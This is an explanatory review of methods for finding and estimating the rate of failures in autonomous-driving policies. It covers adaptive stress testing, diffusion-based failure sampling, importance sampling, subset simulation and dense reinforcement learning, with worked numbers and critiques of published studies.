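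The number of runs grows quickly with the number of parameters. Six parameters with 20 values each give 64 million combinations. At 47 seconds per run, the average in the truck study described below, one machine would need about 96 years to run them all.

Searching one family of scenarios also misses every failure that depends on changing something the family holds constant. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the condition that triggers an error, such as glare that makes the camera miss a vehicle, from the traffic situation that makes the error dangerous, such as a short distance to that vehicle. Either one alone usually doesn't cause a collision, since the car's tracking software can compensate for a single missed detection. A search that varies gaps and speeds only in good light would never find a collision that requires both glare and a short gap.

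### Free disturbances and short descriptions

The alternative is to let the tester choose a new disturbance at every time step. In one test from *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024), the tester falsifies the position and velocity that a car perceives for another vehicle at a junction. The tester sets four numbers at each of 24 steps, so a single run has 96 adjustable values. Such a search can find failures caused by disturbances that no engineer thought to turn into a parameter. But when a run ends in a collision, it is hard to tell which of the 96 values mattered.

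Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, limited the tester to disturbances that satisfy a short logical rule. Their simulated car follows the intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard formula for keeping a distance, with extra rules for junctions. It tries to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. At each step, the oncoming driver does nothing unusual with probability 0.976, while a burst of acceleration or a flick of the indicator has a probability of 0.001.

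A program started with 1,000 random rules and combined and altered the best of them over 30 generations, favouring rules that led to probable collisions. For one starting position, it found a rule in which the oncoming car switches on its indicator at the first step but drives straight on. The tested car predicts a turn and pulls across the other car's path. Of the runs that followed this rule, 99.4% ended in a collision. An engineer can see immediately from the rule what went wrong.

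Restricting the tester to a short rule also made the failures it found more probable. The rule specifies one unusual event, and the simulator draws everything else from the ordinary disturbance model. The average probability of a disturbance was 0.82 in these collisions. It was 0.15 in collisions found by a comparison tester, which chose all seven possible disturbances equally often and so added many rare events that did not contribute to the crash. The comparison does not count the simulated runs needed to find the rule, of which there were at least 30,000. Short rules can also miss part of a problem. For another starting position, the best rule caused a collision in only 16.4% of runs.

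### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing (AST), the tester is itself a reinforcement learning agent. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) defines its goal as the most likely path from a starting state to a failure. The search is a decision process like the driver's own, except that each action is a disturbance a. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out how to design the reward. In a simple form, it is

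R = 0 if a collision has just happened,

R = −α − βd if time has run out without a collision,

R = log p(a) after any other step.

Here p(a) is the probability of the disturbance, d is the final distance between the car and the other road user, and α and β are positive constants.

The reward uses the logarithm of each disturbance's probability because rewards add up while probabilities multiply. Two independent disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 have a joint probability of 0.001. Their rewards are −2.3 and −4.6, which add up to −6.9, the logarithm of 0.001. If α is large enough, any run with a collision has a higher total reward than a run without one, and the most probable collision has the highest total reward.

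The distance term gives partial credit for near misses. In Koren and colleagues' pedestrian-crossing example, α is 100,000 and β is 10,000. The agent loses 130,000 points if the car misses the pedestrian by 3 metres and 110,000 if it misses by 1 metre, so the agent learns to bring the car and pedestrian together.

It is sensible to fix the most probable failure first, but many less likely failures can together be more dangerous. The agent may also settle on a failure that is not the most probable. Once it can reliably cause one kind of collision, it gains little by looking for another. This narrowing is called mode collapse.

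### Diffusion-based failure sampling

Delecki and colleagues designed diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) to find many kinds of failure. It trains a diffusion model to generate disturbance sequences. DiFS first draws a large batch of sequences from the ordinary disturbance model, runs each one in a simulator, and scores it by how close the simulation came to failure, for instance by the smallest distance between two vehicles.

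The program then sets a threshold so that the most dangerous runs, often half the batch, fall below it. If half the runs came within 12 metres of another vehicle, the first threshold is 12 metres. The diffusion model learns to generate a sequence for any requested distance, and the program requests distances between 0 and 12 metres. The new batch might have a threshold of 7 metres. The program retrains the model on the most dangerous samples so far and repeats the process until the threshold corresponds to a collision. It doesn't request only collisions from the start because the model has hardly any examples of them yet.

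One test problem, in which a controller balances a pendulum that can fall left or right, shows why this should reduce mode collapse. An AST agent that has learned to push the pendulum left gets no extra reward for also learning to push it right, whereas the diffusion model learns from all the dangerous samples, whichever way the pendulum fell. Delecki and colleagues report that DiFS represented the range of failures better than AST and a simpler sampling method. They allowed it 50,000 to 100,000 simulated runs per problem, far more than a slow commercial simulator can provide.

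### A commercial truck planner

Most of the systems tested were simple. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The researchers came from Stanford and Torc Robotics, which also helped fund the work. The planner samples many long paths, uses a hierarchy of rules to choose among them, and improves the result by optimisation.

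In the test scene, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a motorway. At each step the tester adds an error to the position that the truck perceives for this vehicle. The errors in the disturbance model follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations in metres of

σₓ = 0.02x + 1 lengthwise and σᵧ = 0.00625y + 0.2 sideways,

where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, that is 2 metres lengthwise and 0.22 metres sideways.

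Warner and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, the largest errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring them on a real sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This avoids expensive measurements, but it limits only the size of the errors, not their pattern. The reward treats errors at different steps as independent, so it assigns 20 errors in a row to the left a probability of about one in a million. A badly aligned camera can produce such a run every time, even if each error is small.

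After 1,000 training runs for each search method, the results were as follows.

| Method | Test runs | Collision rate | Average log-probability of a collision run | Typical impact speed | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random runs | 2,000 | 0% | – | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | 12.8 m/s | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | 10.7 m/s | $0.52 |

(The impact speeds are the square roots of the average squared speeds in the study. The 3.1% stands for nine collisions, which is 3.0% of 300.)

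Warner and colleagues write that both methods found failures in just 300 runs, but that count excludes training. With training included, DiFS caused about 33 collisions in 1,300 runs. Ordinary random testing caused none in 2,000 runs, so the searches clearly worked. Under the same random testing, a truck driven by the IDM collided in 40.1% of runs, which suggests that the errors are large and that the commercial planner handles them well.

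The log-probabilities matter as much as the collision rates. They differ by about 1,380, so if the runs were equally long, a typical DiFS collision was about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as probable under the noise model as a typical AST collision. AST mostly found errors so extreme that the noise model would practically never produce them. The DiFS collisions were each about as probable as an individual ordinary run, but such collisions are still rare because harmless sequences vastly outnumber harmful ones.

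### Why these are not road failure rates

A collision rate of 94.6% means that the AST agent had learned to cause collisions, and the rate depends heavily on the agent's settings. In preliminary trials of 300 runs with the same truck planner, an α of 1,000 gave a collision rate of 72% and an average log-probability of −2,124, while an α of 10,000 gave 96% and −5,360.

The 3.1% is also the share of collisions among sequences that a program generated to be dangerous, so it is not an accident rate. Converting it into a failure probability would require the importance-sampling weights, and that probability would apply only to runs in this simulator with a cut-in and errors at the limit of the specification. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the difference between simulation and reality.

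### Recurring noise patterns

To find out what the AST collisions had in common, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA) to 300 of them. PCA describes each sequence of errors as an average plus varying amounts of a few basic patterns, chosen to account for as much of the variation as possible. A second program sorted the patterns into three groups. Warner and colleagues then converted each group back into a typical sequence of position errors, which they call an "eigenfailure".

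All three patterns caused collisions again when replayed, both in the original scene and in similar ones. The trained agent also caused a collision in all 200 runs in which the other vehicle cut in 5 metres nearer or farther away. The failures therefore do not depend on one exact starting position, and an engineer can test a repair with three patterns instead of 300 sequences. The largest values in the patterns fell just before the collision, which indicates when an error does most harm.

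The three groups are weaker evidence of three separate faults. The sorting method, K-means, produces as many groups as the user requests, and the first three patterns explained only about 40% of the variation in the lengthwise errors. The sideways errors followed nearly the same pattern throughout, a sign of the mode collapse that Warner and colleagues report for AST. The errors only had to shift the perceived vehicle to the left to cause the collision, but the agent also learned to shift it to the right beforehand, which was unnecessary.

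### Avoidable and unavoidable collisions

Some collisions found this way are not planner failures, because no planner could have prevented them. Warner and colleagues sorted the nine DiFS collisions by the braking needed to avoid them. Four would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck cannot do, so they count these as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

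The split is not entirely clear. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Unless the other vehicle entered the lane that late, braking a moment earlier could have stopped the truck in time, so the planner may have contributed to the crash. The five planner failures also need a qualification, because the calculation uses the vehicles' true positions while the planner used false ones.

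A better test of whether a collision was avoidable is to rerun it with the car driving differently. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewound each simulated collision by two seconds and reran it with the other vehicles free to react. They first tried up to 100 different planner settings. If none avoided the collision, a separate policy, trained to choose the action least likely to end in a crash, took over the car.

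One study tested a planner based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in 15,000 runs at a junction with crossing traffic. The other cars drove in 50 different styles, all learned through reinforcement learning and all reasonably competent. There were 235 collisions. Different settings would have avoided 102 of them, and the safer policy would have avoided another 53. The study counted the remaining 80 as unavoidable, although a better safe policy might have prevented some of them. With 50 driving styles that were similar to each other, the same number of runs produced 23 collisions, 11 of them counted as unavoidable.

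In one avoidable collision, the car in front stopped while turning a corner. The tested car began to brake, but its planner considers only vehicles within a certain angle. Once the stopped car was outside that angle, the tested car accelerated into it. A wider angle would prevent this collision but might make the car brake for vehicles that are no threat. The cars in this simulator never exceeded 2 m/s, so the proportions are weak evidence about faster traffic.

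### What carries over to learned policies

Neither AST nor DiFS uses the truck planner's rules, so both would work on a neural network with the same inputs and outputs. Koren and colleagues describe an AST problem in which the system under test is a neural network, though a tiny one that balances a pole on a moving cart.

An end-to-end driving policy is harder to test because it works directly from camera images. There may be no list of vehicle positions for the tester to falsify, so the tester has to alter the images or the behaviour of other road users. The simulator also has to produce new images at every step, so long searches take a lot of computation.

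The specific failures are much less likely to carry over to a network. The three noise patterns depend on how one planner responds to a cut-in, and a network may respond to something different, such as a parked vehicle's appearance. The developer also has to repeat the search after each retraining. *SPHINX* (2026) notes that many learned driving policies still have systematic weaknesses in rare or ambiguous traffic, so there should be failures to find.

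### Narrowing a corridor until the policy should stop

A collision search rewards the tester only for crashes, so it can overlook a policy that stops when it should go. Standard driving scores can favour a policy that keeps going when it should stop. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, measure both errors with failure-boundary profiles. They vary one quantity in a scenario family, include versions where the policy should stop, and record how often it attempts to pass (commitment) and how often it passes without contact (competence).

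In Bulat and colleagues' main example, two parked cars in the CARLA simulator leave a corridor that narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and they count the corridor as blocked below 2.30 metres to allow for mirrors and some clearance. They find the widths at which commitment and competence each fall to one half. If a policy keeps committing at widths where it no longer passes cleanly, it drives into the parked cars.

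They also calculate a decision accuracy,

DA = ½ [P(clean pass | passable) + P(stop | blocked)].

A policy that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that passes every open corridor cleanly but never stops. The final score averages the corridor score with the scores from two families in which the car must turn left across oncoming traffic and sometimes has to wait for a gap. The expert in the table is a rule-based driver given exact positions, and the other policies are learned.

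| Driver | Stops at a blocked corridor (of 12) | CARLA driving score when blocked | Waits for oncoming traffic (of 29) | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 12 | 37.8 | 13 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 39.1 | 6 | 0.60 |
| TF++ | 12 | 40.6 | 0 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 39.2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 52.2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 36.1 | 3 | 0.26 |

SimLingo earned the highest driving score at the blocked corridor by forcing its way through every time. The score multiplies the distance completed by a penalty for offences, so a car can gain more by finishing the route than it loses by hitting the parked cars. Hitting them doesn't always lead to a net gain, as BridgeDrive showed when it pushed one parked car up to 55 metres. Four of the five learned drivers in the table have a lower decision accuracy than a car that never moves.

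Stopping at an obstacle was also a different skill from waiting for traffic. TF++ stopped at every blocked corridor but never waited for a gap between oncoming cars. In another family of scenarios, a vending machine stood partly in the lane, leaving enough room to pass. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, and so did TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from the expert's driving.

Each width had only three runs, and CARLA can give different results for identical commands, so small differences between drivers mean little. The labels also depend on chosen margins. Changing them left the expert and TFv6 at the top and SimLingo and BridgeDrive at the bottom, but reordered the drivers in between.

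Bulat and colleagues also used the profiles to check how further training affected a warehouse robot that must pass between stacks of goods. In a type of aisle that the training did not include, the original robot passed cleanly through 11 of 35 open gaps and stopped at all 15 blocked ones. After further training of its whole network on demonstrations from other aisles, it passed through all 35 open gaps but drove into the stacks at all 15 blocked ones. A developer who counted only successful passes would have seen a large improvement and missed the new collisions.

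### Training on the failures

Training a policy on its failures can also make it too cautious. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, guard against this with pairs of scenes. In one scene a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and in the other the vehicle is there but the pedestrian isn't. The main parameter of these scenes is the time to collision when the pedestrian becomes visible, which ranges from 1.1 to 2 seconds.

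After each round of training, the program measures the failure rate in four ranges of this time and divides the next round's new scenes among the ranges in proportion to their failure rates. If the rates are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the hardest range gets 40% of the new scenes and the easiest gets 10%. A rule-based driver shows the policy what to do in each scene.

Over five rounds, the share of test scenes without a predicted collision rose from 39.0% to 76.5% for a policy called ReCogDrive, which braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3% of the scenes without a pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues left pedestrian-free scenes out of the training, the collision-free rate rose to 94.4%, but only because the policy braked indiscriminately. Detailed measurements also showed, as the collision figures could not, that the policy had learned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle but still braked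 only weakly once the pedestrian appeared. On a real car, the policy passed safely in four of five trials, compared with one of five before training, but there were too few trials to rule out luck.

In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from recorded driving instead of designing dangerous situations. Their base policy learns by imitation to choose from a fixed set of trajectories. A simple simulator then runs the policy's plans in the recorded scenes and marks the scenes where the car hits something or leaves the road. This selected 5,340 of about 50,000 scenes for further training.

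A second program rebuilds each marked scene from the recordings with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. The simulator can move vehicles in the rebuilt scene and draw the view from new camera positions. A diffusion model generates new behaviour for the other road users, such as a sharper cut-in, so one recorded scene can become hundreds.

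The policy practises in these scenes by reinforcement learning. The objective is to maximise the expected value of

R − λ Σₜ KL(π(·|oₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|oₜ)),

where R is the total reward for safety, comfort and progress, and oₜ is what the car observes at time t. KL measures how far the probabilities that the new policy π gives to the possible trajectories have moved from those of the original policy π_ref. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to its original driving. Ordinary recordings mixed into the training serve the same purpose.

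Li, Chen and colleagues tested the result in 288 difficult scenes built from nuPlan recordings. A run counts as a success if the car drives for four seconds without colliding or leaving the road.

| Further training | Success | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Common recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Rare recorded scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
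| Replays of synthetic rare scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| The policy's own driving in rare scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| The same, with generated traffic (the full method) | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method cut failures by more than half, and the car made slightly more progress than with the base policy. Recordings of rare scenes did not raise the success rate, so finding the failures helped only when the policy also experienced the results of its own actions. With the replays, the policy succeeded nearly as often as with the full method, but much of that seems to come from timid driving, since the car made the least progress of all.

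The improvement was larger than the gain from doubling the recorded driving in the original training. Li, Chen and colleagues estimate that recordings alone would have to grow 10 to 14 times to match it, but they got that figure by extrapolating a curve well beyond their data.

They then applied the method to a development version of Huawei's driving system, whose base policy had learned from 80,000 hours of driving. They trained the policy further on a million generated clips and five million ordinary ones. In simulation on the car's own computer, collisions fell by 45.5% in 643 rare cut-in tests, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8% in 1,206 rare interactions. In 10,986 common tests, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2% and with stationary ones by 20.0%. The headline figure of 45.5% is the largest of these four reductions, and the percentages don't show how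 many collisions remained.

The method can find only the kinds of failure that occur in its recordings, and the reconstructed images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. Repeating the whole process to remove newly discovered failures made the smaller nuPlan policy unstable. Luo and colleagues had better results over five rounds, but with larger networks and a much narrower task.

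The retrained Huawei policy drove about 200 kilometres on roads in Shanghai without an intervention by the safety driver. The base policy needed one intervention, when it failed to respond to a car cutting in. If both policies needed an intervention every 200 kilometres on average, each would still have about a 37% chance of completing a drive of that length without one.

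## Statistical estimates of how often a policy fails

Testers estimate a policy's failure probability p by sampling from a model of the disturbances in ordinary driving. A 200-kilometre drive cannot establish how often a good policy fails, and neither can a search that deliberately causes collisions.

### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling, draws N runs from the disturbance model and divides the number of failures by N. A run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of N independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the typical relative error,

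ε = √[(1 − p)/(pN)],

so a tester who wants a relative error of ε needs

N = (1 − p)/(pε²)

runs. When p is small, this many runs produces about 1/ε² failures, which is why estimating the expected crash penalty to within 10% took about 100 crashes. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the example of a failure probability of one in a billion, which takes 100 billion runs to estimate to within 10%. At one second per run, a single computer would need about 3,200 years.

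If a policy fails with probability p per run, far fewer than 1/p runs will most likely produce no failures, giving an estimate of zero. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. If the failure probability shrinks exponentially as the failure gets more extreme, and the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate will almost certainly be wrong by more than any chosen percentage below 100.

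### How importance sampling reduces the cost

Importance sampling draws the runs from a different distribution, the sampler, which produces failures more often. Let m(x) be the probability density of a disturbance x under the disturbance model, and q(x) its density under the sampler. Each failure then counts as w(x) = m(x)/q(x) instead of 1, so a disturbance that the sampler makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The expected result of a run is

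∫ 1{failure} [m(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx = ∫ 1{failure} m(x) dx = p,

because q cancels out. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the sampler can produce every failure that is possible under the disturbance model.

Suppose the only disturbance is a sensor error x, which follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1), and the policy fails when x exceeds 4.75. The failure probability is about 1.0 in a million, and plain sampling needs about 98 million runs to estimate it to within 10%.

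Now let the sampler be a bell curve of the same width centred at 4.75, so that half the runs fail. The weight is

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x − 4.75)²/2) = e^(11.28 − 4.75x).

A failure at x = 4.75 counts as about 0.0000126, and one at 5.75, which is much less likely under the disturbance model, counts as about 0.0000001. The average over all runs, with successes counting as zero, is again 1.0 in a million. The average squared result is about 6.4p², so the variance of a single run is about 5.4p². Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 5.4/0.1², or about 540 runs, roughly 180,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

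A perfect sampler would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under the disturbance model. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so a single run would give p exactly. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing p, but many methods are designed to approximate it.

### A sampler that misses most of the failures

Suppose the policy also fails when x is below −4.5. The true failure probability is now about 4.4 in a million, and more than three quarters of it comes from the new region. The sampler centred at 4.75 draws a value below −4.5 only about once in 10²⁰ runs, and a failure at −4.5 would be weighted as about 150 trillion failures. The estimate is correct on average only because of these rare, heavily weighted results.

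A tester who makes 540 runs gets an estimate of about 1.0 in a million, and the spread of the results suggests an error of about 10%. A million runs would reduce the apparent error to about 0.2%, but the estimate would still be less than a quarter of the true value, and the tester could not detect this from the results.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this happens in general with two such regions and a sampler centred on one of them. As the thresholds move outwards, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the apparent error almost certainly stays modest for any practical number of runs.

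If the tester knows about both regions, a sampler that draws half its runs around 4.75 and half around −4.5 estimates the total to within 10% in about 690 runs. But with a black-box policy, the tester has to find the regions first.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches for a good sampler in rounds. The tester chooses a family of samplers, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre, and starts from the disturbance model. In each round, a program draws a batch of runs, treats the most dangerous 1% as failures for that round, and uses the weights to fit the next sampler to them.

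In the example with a single failure region, the most dangerous 1% of the first batch begins at 2.33 and averages 2.67, which becomes the centre of the next sampler. About 2% of that sampler's runs exceed 4.75, so the program can use real failures from then on. The final centre is about 4.9.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to traffic on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic on that road drove the five cars surrounding the car under test. The sampler could adjust the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, as well as 404 weights in the network that controlled them. O'Kelly and colleagues limited how far those weights could change, partly to keep the driving human-like.

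A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The learned sampler generated traffic that boxed the car in, with the cars behind it driving about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. Each processor could simulate traffic up to 30 times faster than real time. From these two gains, O'Kelly and colleagues calculate a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over road testing.

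Those figures leave out the search for the sampler. For a policy that used lidar (laser range-finding), the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and the estimate took another 100,000 runs. At the strictest threshold, the estimate had a standard error of 45%. Plain sampling with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had an error of about 37%, according to its standard formula. The search is therefore worthwhile only if failures are rarer than the roughly 12 in a million in this test, or if the tester can reuse the sampler.

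They also tested an end-to-end policy that drove mainly from camera images, with 50,000 runs per method for the estimates:

| Time-to-collision threshold | Cross-entropy estimate, per million runs | Plain estimate, per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 59 ± 18 | 113 ± 46 |
| 0.23 s | 130 ± 29 | 206 ± 62 |
| 0.24 s | 190 ± 31 | 432 ± 90 |
| 0.25 s | 452 ± 135 | 675 ± 113 |

O'Kelly and colleagues emphasise that the cross-entropy estimates generally have smaller errors than the plain ones. But all four are also lower than the plain estimates, which could mean that the sampler missed a kind of failure. The difference could also be due to chance, especially as the four rows are not independent.

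### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, needs no weights. It breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. In the example with a single region, an error above 4.75 has a probability of about one in a million. About a tenth of all errors exceed 1.28, a tenth of those exceed 2.33, and the same pattern continues at 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Each of these six probabilities is easy to estimate, and multiplying them gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

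In a driving test, the levels can be distances to the nearest vehicle. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) describes a version that sets its levels as it goes. A program makes a batch of runs, discards the safest ones and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then varies the copies at random, while keeping them consistent with the disturbance model and at least as dangerous as the current level. The program repeats these steps until the level corresponds to a failure.

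For a failure probability p, the variance of the subset simulation estimate relative to p² grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p. When p is one in a million, log(1/p) is about 14 and 1/p is a million. Subset simulation can still miss failures. If a dangerous kind of run looks safe until late in the process, the early cuts may discard every run that would have led to it. Norden and colleagues note that the failures the method finds depend on the number of samples and on how well the random changes explore.

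They used the method to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, which uses neural networks for perception. In simulated motorway traffic, they estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations plain sampling would have needed. Warner and colleagues, who tested the commercial truck planner in 2026, write that researchers had previously demonstrated learned importance sampling only on simpler academic planners. The OpenPilot test is arguably an earlier exception.

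Some companies already use subset simulation and similar techniques, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods with comments from industry practitioners. The practitioners consider the large number of variables in a traffic scene the main limitation of subset simulation.

### Neural bridge sampling

Subset simulation treats a run just short of the current level as worthless. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), replace this hard cut with a gradual one. If f(x) is a safety score and runs with f(x) ≤ γ are failures, each stage multiplies the density of a safe run by

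e^(−β(f(x) − γ))

and leaves the density of failures unchanged. At first β is 0, which gives the ordinary disturbance model. As β rises, safe runs become less and less likely. When β is 1, a run that is 2 points short of failure has its density multiplied by 0.14.

A smooth cut lets the program calculate which small change to x would make a run more dangerous, and use this to guide the random changes. The program estimates the failure probability by comparing each stage with the next. This works best if the stages overlap, so a neural network reshapes each one to resemble the same bell curve.

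Sinha and colleagues allowed each method the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials, which is the square root of the study's mean squared error.

| System under test | Failure probability, per million | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 16 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
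| Landing rocket in gusts of wind | 23 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car, whose failures form a thin and very irregular region. Earlier researchers had formally verified that car's controller, but only for starts from rest. Adding a tiny random starting speed produced the 16 failures per million.

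The two racers are learned policies that drive from images in a simple racing game. AttentionAgentRacer has a slightly higher average score than the other racer, 903 against 899, but fails badly about 2.6 times as often. The reference figures come from 2 million plain runs of each racer, in which AttentionAgentRacer failed badly about 50 times and the other about 19 times, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The racers' errors in the table include only the spread between trials, because the reference figures are uncertain.

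### Dense reinforcement learning

Weights become unstable in long tests because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose the weight at each of 100 independent steps averages 1 and has a variance of only 0.1. The variance of the product is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or nearly 14,000, so a few runs with enormous weights dominate the estimate.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) limits variance by changing little of the traffic's behaviour. The surrounding cars drive as people do in recorded traffic, except that a selected car is sometimes made more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre. If a car would normally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at some moment and the sampler raises this to 1 in 2, a cut-in has a weight of 0.0002 and no cut-in a weight of about 2. Steps at which the sampler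 changes no probabilities have a weight of exactly 1 and add no variance.

A neural network learns when to intervene and how strongly. It is penalized for each crash, in the simplest case in proportion to the square of the weight, so it learns to make the estimate less variable and not merely to cause crashes. Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning has almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore discard every step at which a crash isn't realistically possible and join the remaining steps together. When they trained cars simply to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, but one trained on all the data didn't.

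In the main simulation, a car drives 400 metres on a two-lane motorway and crashes about 0.16 times per million runs. Feng and colleagues wanted a 90% confidence interval of ±30%, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.18. Plain sampling needed 190 million runs, as the formula predicts, and their method needed 91,000 on average. The second figure excludes the runs needed to train the traffic, but the same trained traffic also worked for a second driving model, with a speed-up of about 1,000 times. On a simulated roundabout in Germany, their method reduced the number of runs from 8.9 million to 3,760.

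Feng and colleagues checked the motorway result against 234 million plain runs. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but the weighted rates matched the plain ones, overall and for each type of crash. The plain runs produced only about 37 crashes, so they confirm the overall rate to within roughly 16%, and the rates for rare types less precisely. One variant of the training, which collected its data with the same sampler that it was improving, underestimated the crash rate, an error that would have been hard to notice without the plain runs.

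The researchers then put a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual cars. The estimates reached the required precision after 156 and 117 tests, while plain sampling would have needed an estimated 25 million and 21 million. These are the most impressive speed-ups in the study, but also the least certain. Nobody can run 25 million track tests to check them, and the decision to stop after 156 relied on the apparent error, which can be small even if the sampler misses most failures. Because the surrounding cars were virtual, the tests are also weak evidence about whether the car's sensors would detect real ones.

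Other researchers have trained samplers that act at every step. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimated a failure probability of about 0.4% in a small grid world, using 552 episodes on average, compared with about 19,300 for plain sampling. Corso and colleagues train several samplers together so that different ones can cover different kinds of failure. This makes missing a region less likely but doesn't rule it out.

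### Certificates against underestimation

Arief and colleagues define an efficiency certificate as a guarantee that the estimate p̂ has a relative error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the number of runs needed grows at most polynomially in log(1/p). For a sampler built from normal distributions, the certificate requires one centred at every dominating point, which is roughly the most probable failure in each part of the failure region. In the worked example, these points are 4.75 and −4.5.

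No tester can be sure of having found every dominating point of a black box, so Arief and colleagues settle for a relaxed certificate,

P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ.

The estimate may be too high, which is the less dangerous error in a safety test, but it is very unlikely to be much too low.

Deep-PrAE first collects failures and successes using any existing search method. It then trains a neural network to separate them and adjusts the boundary until the predicted failure region contains every real failure. This is possible only if the failures are orthogonally monotone, meaning that if one disturbance causes a failure, any disturbance at least as extreme in every variable does too. Each successful run then shows that all cases milder in every variable are safe, and the method treats everything else as a possible failure. An optimisation program finds all the dominating points of the enlarged region,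 and importance sampling estimates the region's probability. If the network is poor, the region is too large and the estimate is too high, but it is still a valid upper bound.

A cut-in fits the assumption quite well. If the car avoids a collision at a gap of 20 metres and a speed difference of 12 m/s, it should also avoid one at a longer gap and a smaller speed difference. A pedestrian crossing may not fit, because someone who crosses faster than usual could be in the car's path when it arrives, while someone who crosses faster still would already be out of the way.

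In a test with two dominating points and a known answer, a cross-entropy search with a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimate was about 50% too low, although the apparent error was mostly below 5%. Multilevel splitting underestimated the answer by 30–40%. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper and lower bounds, even though its first stage used samples from the same faulty search.

Arief and colleagues also tested a car controlled by the intelligent driver model. The car follows a vehicle that changes its acceleration at random every four seconds for a minute. Single-curve cross-entropy and splitting gave lower estimates than the other methods, probably because they missed failures. Plain sampling never produced a crash, so there is no reference value to check the estimates against. The researchers describe this problem as close to orthogonally monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly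 apply to it.

### Certifying a set of starting states

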